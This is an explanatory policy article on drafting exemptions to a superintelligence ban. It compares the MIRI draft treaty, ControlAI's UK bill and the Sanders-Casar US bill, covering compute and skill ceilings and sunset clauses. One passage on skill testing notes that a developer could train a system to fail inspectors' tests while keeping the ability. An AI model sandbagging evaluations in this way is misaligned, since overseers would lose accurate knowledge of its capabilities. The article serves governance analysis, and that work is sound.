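# How to draft exemptions to a superintelligence ban so that they do not expand

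## What a superintelligence ban would still allow, and how exemptions grow

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Supporters argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that a single failure could end in human extinction. Researchers published a full draft treaty in November 2025, and legislators introduced bills in the British Parliament and the United States Congress in September 2026. None of these texts is in force.

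People who draft superintelligence bans do not want to outlaw all AI. Doctors use it to read scans, carmakers use it to steer cars, and chemists use it to look for drugs. A ban therefore has to exempt some AI, and the exemptions can grow. For example, governments can widen an exemption for medical software in small steps, each reasonable at the time, until it covers the systems the drafters wanted to stop.

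### Four terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though each draft law or treaty defines it differently. The general definition is hard to turn into law because it describes a finished product, and legislators want to stop the work well before anyone finishes it. The November 2025 draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict an AI system's abilities before its developer has trained it.

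Narrow AI is AI built for one application or field, such as protein design or driving. Its opposite is a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. The two are hard to separate because a developer can take a general-purpose model, train it further on hospital records and sell it as a medical product that can still write software.

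Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Drafters like it because a developer can estimate it, and an inspector can check it, before the model exists. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. They estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

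An exemption, or carve-out, is a provision that allows something the ban would otherwise forbid. A chess program needs no exemption from a superintelligence ban because it is clearly not a superintelligence. Exemptions become necessary when a ban also covers earlier, more ordinary work, which drafters include because nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous. Exemption creep is the growth of exemptions, by formal change or by practice, beyond what the parties first agreed.

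### Two ways to write a permission

A drafter can list the allowed uses, such as medical research and self-driving cars, and ban everything else above some level of concern. Or the drafter can set a limit and allow everything below it, whatever the purpose.

A list of permitted purposes is easy to explain and defend to the public. A health minister can point to the word "medicine" and tell voters that the treaty protects it. But the purpose people use a system for is weak evidence of what kind of system it is. Two laboratories can both be doing medical research while one trains a program that recognises tumours and the other trains a general reasoning system that happens to read medical journals.

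A limit is harder to get around because it does not depend on how people describe their work. But it also catches harmless projects that happen to be large, whose owners will ask for exceptions, and it goes out of date as developers learn to get more capability from fewer resources.

The three current texts mix the two methods in different proportions.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A treaty that banned only that would need almost no exemptions. But Article I of their proposed treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody can tell when further progress would produce it. The treaty therefore prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for those above 10^22,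 and restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Under Article II, any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. This would apply even to a hospital consortium that trained a scan-reading model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without asking permission.

Much stays legal without any exemption. Companies may keep running their existing models on chips that inspectors monitor. Anyone may train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the treaty's technical body, and may keep small numbers of AI chips outside the monitored sites.

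The exemptions themselves are in Article IV, paragraph 4. The technical body may authorise carve-outs for medical technology, driverless cars and model safety tests, and for "other activities" that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, can veto them. The carve-outs may permit training runs above the prohibited level, and the paragraph sets no maximum size for those runs and no expiry date for the carve-outs.

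MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from May 2026, describes these carve-outs as specialised training runs, such as those for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but the paragraph itself does not include the word "narrow". As written, a very large general-purpose model could qualify as medical technology if the Director-General deemed it safe and neither country objected. This is plainly not what the drafters intended, but a later Director-General would have only the text to apply.

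Article VIII, on research, has a better test. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, but only if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A project therefore does not qualify just because it is in one of these fields. The remaining difficulty is who judges whether the work advances general capabilities, and the draft gives that job to a research division staffed by representatives of the parties.

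Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and that someone should refine it to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. A ban that starts out broader will give more people good reasons to ask for exemptions.

### The UK bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, produced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026.

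The published draft contains no list of permitted uses. It defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's account of the bill as Sobel introduced it, gives the same definition. The draft also covers work that could lead to such a system. It would be a crime to set out to improve an AI system materially in any of four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. The draft would also prohibit automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and development with little human direction.

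Narrow AI is legal under this scheme because it falls outside the prohibited skills, and no clause exempts it by name. A tumour-recognition program, for example, does not get better at hacking. A developer who set out to improve a medical model in one of the four skills could not rely much on its medical purpose as a defence, because Section 7 rules out the defences that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind" or was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Both exclusions apply only to intentional development. For reckless development, a separate offence, a court would ask what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done.

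This is the strictest of the three texts on purposes and has no exemptions, but what it permits can still expand because its permissions sit inside its definitions. An improvement in a skill is "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase, so the threshold changes with expert opinion. The prohibition doesn't cover automated AI research if a human has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage. In a company that runs hundreds of such stages a week, approval could become a matter of clicking a button. The draft closes this gap by treating nominal human involvement as no involvement, but only in its section on the four skills.

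The Home Secretary would also write the detailed precautions that developers must take. A later Home Secretary could loosen them by regulation, after laying a written justification before Parliament, and the looser version would stand unless Parliament voted it down.

The bill would also oblige the government to seek a treaty prohibiting superintelligence worldwide. Under Section 32, the treaty should include the ban itself, controls on the ingredients, verification, and provisions for bringing in other states. The section doesn't list permitted uses, so negotiators who followed it would have to improvise exemptions during the talks, when it is hard to draft them carefully.

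The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which an individual MP sponsors without government support. Such bills rarely become law and often serve to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

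### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

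The sponsors' public summaries list no exempt uses and do not define "advanced", so a company with a large medical model could not tell from them whether the pause would stop its work. After the pause, the department's rules and its decisions about individual systems would determine which AI was legal. That amounts to permission by licence, in which the limit is whatever the regulator currently approves.

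Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary released with their 3 September announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release on introduction, preserved in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also gives the later version. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

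The summaries may omit details in the statute, but if they are accurate, the change is large. Under the first wording, a system that only matched people at many tasks was a prohibited superintelligence. Under the second, it is an advanced system, which the department could approve. The range of systems that could be legal grew without anyone writing an exemption, so a drafter who restricts only the list of exemptions leaves the ban open to weakening through its definition.

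### Five routes of growth

The simplest way for exemptions to grow is for the parties to add a new category. Suppose that a treaty exempts medicine and driving, and that five years later the parties add AI tutors for schools because no minister wants to vote against helping schoolchildren. Under the MIRI draft, this would not require an amendment, since the Director-General's power over "other activities" already covers it, subject to a veto. The draft leaves the list open because the drafters could not foresee every harmless use, and a closed list would have forbidden some of them.

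People can also start to read an existing category more broadly while its wording stays the same. For example, an exemption for "medical technology" that everyone took to mean scan-reading software could come to cover a general assistant that a hospital chain uses for diagnosis, billing, legal letters and staff rotas. The MIRI draft lets its research division interpret and modify the boundaries of restricted research at the request of researchers, organisations or parties. The division could use this power to tighten the boundaries, but the people with the time and motive to file requests will mostly want approval, and a body that hears mainly from applicants tends to move towards their views.

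In the next case, an exemption grows through habit. During an epidemic, the parties let a health agency train an oversized model for eighteen months, and they extend the permission four times after the epidemic has ended. Each extension is easier than the last, because the agency has hired staff around the model and nobody recalls the original argument. The MIRI carve-outs have no expiry date, so they would continue without any extension. In the ControlAI draft, the six-month limit applies to emergency directions, which the Home Secretary can use to halt a dangerous system, so when the limit is reached the restriction ends and the system may operate again by default.

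An exemption can expand even if its wording and official interpretation stay the same, because the exempt systems can become more capable. A company might retrain its protein-design model each year until the model can plan experiments, write its own code and order materials, all under a permit that still reads "protein design". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, about nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The estimate describes progress without Scher and colleagues' research restrictions, which are meant to slow this trend. Progress also comes in jumps, and in the same estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction in compute on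 its own. Older models can also improve without retraining if users find better ways to prompt them.

The last route requires bad faith, or at least wishful thinking. A company that wants to train a general-purpose agent could register the project as warehouse robotics and add some warehouse data to justify the label. Scher and colleagues evidently expect this, since their proposal would make developers hand over all training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and let the United States and China place auditors inside projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". ControlAI's clause on adjunct research would address the same tactic in court, after the fact.

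The routes also reinforce one another. If inspectors accept a relabelled project once, the next applicant will cite that decision as proof that the category was always that wide.

Drafters have five main devices to keep exemptions from growing, but none covers every way they can grow. A capability ceiling limits a system's power or tested abilities, whatever its purpose. A sunset clause ends an exemption on a set date unless the parties renew it. A renewal review requires the holder to show again that the exemption is needed and safe. A scientific review body assesses the evidence for the parties. Voting rules set how many parties must agree to a change.

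| Route of growth | Device aimed at it | How the device acts |
|---|---|---|
| The parties add a new category | Voting rules | A high threshold lets a minority block the addition; it should protect the ban's definitions as well as the list |
| Officials read an old category more widely | Scientific review body | Scientists, and not the applicant, judge whether the new use matches the evidence for the original exemption |
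| The parties renew a temporary exemption by habit | Sunset clause with a renewal review | The exemption lapses unless its holder makes the case again with fresh evidence |
| Exempt systems become more capable | Capability ceiling | The limit applies to the system as it now is, whatever the permit calls it |
| Developers relabel forbidden work as exempt | Capability ceiling, with a renewal review behind it | The ceiling ignores the label, and the review gives inspectors a regular occasion to compare the label with the work |

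## Capability ceilings that override the permitted use

The clause setting a capability ceiling can be short: "No exemption under this Article covers an AI system above the limit in Annex A, whatever its purpose." A later official could still interpret "medical technology" broadly, but could not use it to exempt a system above the limit, which would be the same for a hospital, a carmaker and an army.

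A capability ceiling is hard to draft because an exemption has to lift some restriction. Scher and colleagues prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If exempt projects also had to stay under 10^24, the exemption would only reduce their paperwork. A drafter therefore needs to set an ordinary limit for everyone else and a higher one that exempt projects may never exceed. The MIRI draft has only the ordinary limit.

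Adding the higher limit would take one sentence, but deciding what it should measure is harder. The options in the three current texts are training compute, tested skills and the outcomes a system could cause.

### Compute

Compute is the only one of these that a regulator can check before the system exists. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, the code, data and estimated compute for any training run above 10^22 FLOP must reach the technical body before the run starts. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Inspectors can also rerun declared work to check whether the declaration was honest. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent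 for using a numerical limit to avoid disputes over wording.

Article II sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model). By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the released models, but a treaty can stop people from training them into stronger ones. For many medical products, the post-training limit is the one that would matter, because a company that wants a hospital assistant will usually adapt an existing model.

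A limit on training compute alone would not catch a developer who found a much better way to train. Article IV therefore adds a list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist, for all runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors check that the training code uses only these methods. A new training algorithm would have to be added to the list before a developer could use it in such a run, even one well under the compute ceiling.

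Developers could still get around a compute limit, most crudely by undercounting operations. Chips can train models with low-precision numbers, and a company could claim that two low-precision operations equal one higher-precision operation. Article II addresses this by counting either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), probably for the same reason.

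Splitting the work is harder to stop. Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding up successive runs, so a company could post-train a model ten times at 9 × 10^22 FLOP without ever crossing the 10^23 limit. Inspectors could refuse permission for the fourth or fifth run, but a cumulative count for each model would be safer than relying on them to notice. The FLOP count also covers only processes that adjust a model's parameters. If a company uses a large existing model to write millions of worked solutions and then trains a small model on them, only the small training run is counted, not the computation used to write the solutions.

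Some improvements cost too little for any of these rules to apply. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within about four months university researchers had added similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 hours on one H100 chip, or roughly $5,600 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The university experiment would therefore probably have stayed below the reporting line, where the approved list does not apply either.

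American legislators have proposed much higher thresholds. The House bill defines an advanced system as one that took at least 10^25 operations to train, The Standard reports, and its pause would also stop companies from modifying or fine-tuning such systems. A Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, starts at 10^26, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. This hundredfold spread partly reflects the thresholds' different purposes, since the MIRI figure sets a prohibition and the 2025 bill would only make developers take part in a federal programme. But nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Even the MIRI team's own limits differ. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* is a web version of the treaty definitions that accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, and according to a note there, one of its limits is twice what the book called clearly safe.

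### How a fixed ceiling loosens

A fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models as training methods improve, without any party voting for the increase. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling five years from now would match a run 3^5, or 243, times as large with today's methods. That is 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times the House bill's threshold for advanced AI.

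The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, but their data fitted anything from 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference after five years:

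| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective growth of a fixed ceiling over five years | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 20 times | 7.8 |
| 3-fold (the MIRI draft's figure) | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 1,024 times | 3.3 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 4,096 times | 2.8 |

These projections extrapolate from progress that Ho and colleagues measured on language tasks up to 2023, and the trend could slow on its own. The ceiling also begins to loosen as soon as the drafters choose the number, so two years of negotiation at the threefold annual rate would loosen it ninefold before the treaty began.

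Limits on research would probably slow the drift, though no one has tried them. Scher and colleagues argue that few people can do the frontier research that their Article VIII restricts, and they put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.4-fold, the ceiling would loosen about fivefold in five years, which would be manageable under a treaty. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, millions know the basics, and nobody inspects runs below 10^22 FLOP. Article II also leaves out methods that improve a finished model without changing its parameters, such as better prompting. The drafters expect some progress that no ban can stop, and under Article XIII the technical body would test new models to find out how much.

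The parties could instead lower the ceiling each year, but they could not do so indefinitely. To offset 243-fold progress, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen unmonitored H100 chips can perform in three days. If progress continued at threefold a year, the ceiling would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the current reporting threshold, after a little over four years. Enforcing it would then require monitoring ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

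A falling ceiling would still provide useful time, and the schedule belongs in the treaty text. If the limit halves every year unless the parties vote to hold it, the rule tightens when they do nothing. The House bill would have the head of its new department adjust the 10^25 line annually, but that official could raise it as well as lower it. In the MIRI draft, the technical body may change the thresholds, subject to either country's veto, so a deadlock between Washington and Beijing would leave the number unchanged and the ceiling would, in effect, keep loosening.

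### The ceiling and biology models

A ceiling can also be too low, as the 10^24 FLOP line already is for some of the work that a medical exemption is meant to protect. EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, its 2024 model, which is 7 per cent over the line.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learns from DNA sequences. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per unit of data, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither project could have gone ahead under the MIRI draft without an exemption. Evo 2's developers would also have needed to get its unusual architecture onto the approved list.

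The ceiling would not shut down medical AI. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program behind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, used only a few times 10^21 FLOP by outside estimates, and its developers would not have had to report it. As methods improve, biologists will get more out of 10^24 FLOP, so a fixed ceiling will restrict them less each year. But the ceiling is too strict for biology now and may be too lax for general systems by 2031.

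DeepSeek-V3, a general model that writes software and essays, used roughly as much compute as Evo 2, so a compute limit alone can't separate them. A higher limit of 10^25 for exempt projects would let Evo 2 grow more than fourfold, but it would give the same room to anyone who trained a chatbot and claimed it was for medicine. The exemption therefore also needs a condition on the training data, all of which inspectors under Article IV already see before training starts. A protein model learns from protein sequences, while a general system needs vast amounts of ordinary text and code. Restricting the data can also limit dangerous abilities within biology. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

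### Tested skill

ControlAI's bill measures systems by four skills (hacking, manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies). It calls these "precursor skills" because they suggest that a system is getting close to superintelligence. The definitions are broad. Acquiring money includes acquiring credit and revenue, and dangerous technologies include robots that can injure people. The definition of manipulation, however, excludes legally protected expression.

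In each case the system must have the skill "independently", which means that any human involvement is nominal or consists of supplying resources and carrying out the system's instructions. The ceilings therefore don't cover a great deal of narrow AI. A chemist who steers a protein-design program through every step is doing the designing, even if the program would be useful to a poisoner. But an agent that chooses a target molecule, orders the materials and runs the laboratory robots while a technician clicks "approve" has the skill independently.

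Inspectors can test for a skill only once a system exists, and by then someone may have copied the system. The bill therefore also requires precautions during development. Developers would have to screen training data for material likely to improve the four skills, and make sure that training does not reward those skills. Later, inspectors could demand access to the system and run their own tests, and could forbid the developer to watch or record them. The developer wants a low score, and if it knew the questions, it could train the system to fail them while keeping the ability. Even an honest low score is limited evidence, because better prompting can raise it later.

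Regulations may set test thresholds to help decide whether an improvement is "material", but a court would treat them as evidence and not as conclusive, so developers have no number below which they are safe. The test is weak because it measures only an increase in the system's own capacity. A company could improve a model's hacking in twenty steps, each too small for an expert to call meaningful, and end up with a model that is very good at hacking. A treaty ceiling should fix a level and compare every version with it. The bill does this in its emergency powers, which apply when a skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security.

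Section 13 also covers abilities that are not precursor skills but could lead to them through shared techniques or knowledge, which the bill calls "transferable gains". For example, a model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at finding holes in it. The same is true in medicine. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US drug company, reversed a program that steers drug searches away from toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

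A ceiling without such a clause would be easy to evade, because a developer could improve the neighbouring ability and let the forbidden one follow. But the clause also makes the ceiling broad, because better general reasoning helps with all four skills. On a strict reading, most work on general assistants would need precautions that nobody yet knows how to design. The bill requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves the Home Secretary to decide how strictly to read the clause. Software companies will dislike a strict reading, though supporters of a ban may welcome it.

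### Why intended benefit is no defence

Of the three texts, the UK bill comes closest to having a clause that overrides purpose. Section 7(3) rules out intended benefit and adjunct research as defences, as well as compliance with an industry code or a voluntary safety commitment.

Suppose a company builds a system to design vaccines, and deliberately trains it to invent dangerous viruses unaided so that it has something to practise on. The company would commit an offence because it intended to improve that skill, even though its purpose was medical and a jury might well sympathise. The prosecution would not need to show that anyone wanted a superintelligence. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and the company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Without section 7(3), almost every defendant would have a defence, since AI developers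 generally believe that their products will benefit people.

The protection is weaker where the improvement was accidental. For the separate offence of recklessness, section 8 presumes a substantial risk if the work has led to a material improvement. Failing to follow the prescribed precautions counts as proof of recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. But a defendant could still argue that a reasonable person would have taken some risk to develop a cancer drug.

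A treaty could borrow the idea in one line: "The expected benefits of a system are not a ground for authorising it above the ceiling." The rule is even more necessary in a treaty than in a criminal court, because a court would look at the work after it had happened, while a treaty body would hear about the benefits before the project began, when they sound most impressive and nobody can check them.

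### Outcome

All three texts define superintelligence at least partly by what it could do to the world. Sanders and Casar, for example, cover systems able to disempower humanity. Such a definition works badly as a capability ceiling, although it describes what people fear and applies however the system is built.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in September 2025, argues that the law has to act before the harm, and that a rule that depends on human extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Other areas of law punish dangerous conditions instead. For example, European data protection authorities can fine a company for weak security even if nobody has broken in. The lawyer also expects companies to push up to the edge of any vague line, as multinationals do with tax, and argues that a ban that is 80 per cent avoidable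 would be useless.

The objection about timing applies less to the current texts than it might seem, because all three refer to what a system is able to do, so a regulator need not wait for it to act. But someone still has to prove the ability, which is impossible before training. After training, testers could not directly test whether a system can destroy humanity. They would have to infer the ability from smaller tests, and the company's experts would dispute the inference.

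The other half of the American definition, AI that exceeds humans in most domains, looks more measurable, but the drafters would have to settle which domains count and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026) points out that regulators would also have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range becomes unacceptable. To stay under the ceiling, a company could keep its system poor at a handful of domains that are easy to count.

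None of the drafts relies on the outcome definition alone. The American bill sets a 10^25 threshold and would also restrict systems that show dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The MIRI draft presumes the worst of anyone who breaks its training limits, and the UK bill uses the four skills. In a ceiling on exemptions, the outcome definition is best kept as a backstop for a system that passes every other test but is plainly dangerous.

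The lawyer would replace outcomes with precise thresholds like those in nuclear control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The post suggests using capabilities as the AI equivalent, such as autonomous replication or systematic deception, and warns that policymakers left to themselves will choose compute caps, which companies will game. But the nuclear comparison supports compute caps more than the lawyer acknowledges, because inspectors can count computing operations much as they weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable way to measure deception.

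Know-how can also make a physical threshold too lax. In 1995 the American analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that a skilled designer needs far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, and that inspectors should lower their threshold to about 1 kilogram.

### Two ceilings in existing law

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a ceiling on exempt uses that has held. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the least peaceful use, including sarin, VX and ricin. Parties may keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. Even if a permitted purpose would justify more, a country may not hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

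The limit applies to the whole country, so exempt laboratories share one allowance and a government cannot raise the total by exempting more of them. The AI drafts have no such national limit. A ceiling on each training run limits how powerful one exempt system can be, but it does not stop a country from licensing two hundred of them or linking several together. A drafter could add a national allowance of, say, 10^26 FLOP a year for all exempt runs above the ordinary limit.

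The best-known breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as Syria's use of sarin after it joined, came from secret weapons programmes rather than an expanded medical exemption. This is decent evidence for the convention's one-tonne cap. But a tonne of sarin is as poisonous today as it was in 1997, whereas 10^24 FLOP will train a more capable model each year, so an AI treaty, unlike the convention, will have to update its cap over time.

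The American definition of hemp set a ceiling on the wrong thing. In 2018 Congress legalised cannabis plants and everything made from them if they contained no more than 0.3 per cent by dry weight of delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound. It meant to let farmers grow hemp for fibre, seed and cannabidiol (CBD), which does not intoxicate. Producers soon found that they could convert legal CBD into delta-8 THC, a close chemical relative of delta-9 that also intoxicates but that the definition did not limit. Others sold flowers rich in THCA, which turns into delta-9 THC when smoked. In 2022 a federal appeals court accepted that hemp-derived delta-8 products fitted the statute's wording, and left it to Congress to close any loophole.

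The percentage limit caused trouble even for delta-9. At 0.3 per cent, a four-gram sweet can legally contain 12 milligrams, which is more than a standard dose in many states that license cannabis. In November 2025 Congress rewrote the definition to count total THC and cap the amount per container, effective a year later. The rewrite had taken seven years, and by then thousands of businesses depended on the loophole and lobbied to keep it.

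Developers would get around a limit on pre-training compute alone by moving their effort into post-training, generated data and better prompting, as hemp producers moved to delta-8, and their systems would still be legally within the limit. The MIRI draft is better than the hemp law here because it counts every kind of training, but it still leaves out prompting and the work of generating data. Adding a ceiling on tested skills would catch much of what the compute ceiling misses, much as testing whether a hemp sweet gets people high would catch delta-8.

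### Who would object, and what they would ask for

Biology laboratories would object first, and they have the strongest case because ESM3 and Evo 2 already exceed the ceiling. They would ask for a higher limit for models trained on biological data. A drafter can safely grant this if the higher limit is also a number and inspectors can check the data. Drug companies may want more, since many would like general systems that read the literature, plan experiments and write code. A condition on training data would not help with such systems, so the companies would ask for an exemption based on purpose, which the ceiling is meant to rule out.

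Security companies would object to a ceiling on hacking skills, because defenders look for weaknesses with the same tools as attackers. Banks and trading firms might worry about a ceiling on acquiring money. Both would ask for an exception for defensive or supervised use. The bill's "independently" test already provides part of that exception, as long as people direct the work.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would want a full exemption. The UK bill does not exempt them, since it binds the Crown. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may see this as unfair. This is still a better concession than a higher ceiling, because it changes how inspectors check the limit without raising it.

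Governments without large models of their own have a different complaint. The MIRI draft would let the owners of the 50 to 100 models already above 10^24 FLOP keep running them, but a country that wanted to train a comparable model in its own languages could not. These governments might ask for a national quota or for guaranteed access to existing models, and access would weaken the ceiling less. The present American administration would object to the whole idea of a ceiling. The Standard notes that an executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, and that critics of the bill fear it would hurt American competitiveness.

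The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good model for writing exceptions. Laboratories use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, in medical and diagnostic work, and the convention's requirement of 30 days' notice for transfers between countries delayed them. The parties waived the advance notice for medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less, but kept the convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals. A company that wants to stretch the exception therefore has to meet the 5-milligram limit as well as show that its purpose is medical or diagnostic.

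## Sunset clauses: making exemptions expire

A capability ceiling limits how powerful an exempt system can become, but an exemption that stays under the ceiling can still outlive its purpose, because someone has to act to end it. A sunset clause ends the exemption on a set date, so whoever wants to keep it has to get it renewed.

Drafters have to choose what expires, how long the term lasts, how often the parties may extend it, and what happens if nobody makes a decision. A poor choice of what expires can end the ban itself, while a poor choice on the other three can make the clause useless.

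### What should expire

Suppose a treaty ends each exemption after two years unless the parties extend it. A government that wants to keep an exemption then has to persuade the others before the deadline. If the treaty itself ended after ten years unless extended, a government that wanted to keep the ban would have to do the persuading, and the ban would lapse along with its exemptions if talks stalled.

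The United States Congress put a general sunset clause of this kind in its 1994 assault weapons ban. The law exempted about 650 hunting and sporting guns by name, and the whole ban was to end after ten years. Congress let it lapse in September 2004, which made the exemptions irrelevant because the banned guns became legal too. Legislators like general sunset clauses because doubters find it easier to vote for a temporary ban than a permanent one.

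The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. A cap on extensions is a good rule for an exemption, but in New START it ended the limits on weapons.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the same problem. In the 1960s West Germany and Italy, among others, did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently, so the drafters required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. In May 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely without a vote. As a result, governments without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm, and many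 of them have complained about slow disarmament ever since. Countries without large AI models would want similar leverage over the United States and China, and some would ask for an end date to get it.

The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for fifteen years, and its limits on centrifuges were due to loosen sooner. Iran could continue some research on better centrifuges in the meantime. When President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, he complained that Iran could comply fully and still be close to a bomb once the limits expired. Supporters of the deal replied, probably correctly, that Iran would never have signed permanent limits. But anyone under a restriction with a known end date can prepare for that date. An AI company facing a ten-year ban could stockpile chips and training methods to use when the ban ends.

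ControlAI's bill has this weakness in its six-month emergency directions to halt dangerous systems. A system may run again if the direction expires without renewal. The Home Secretary may renew a direction any number of times, but must first review it and give Parliament a statement of reasons. A time limit has a decent argument behind it, because a direction can bind a company that has broken no law. But the bill has a better rule for its ordinary precautions, which stay in force while the Home Secretary reassesses the case for them at least every six months. Emergency directions could work the same way if the company had a right to ask a court to lift them.

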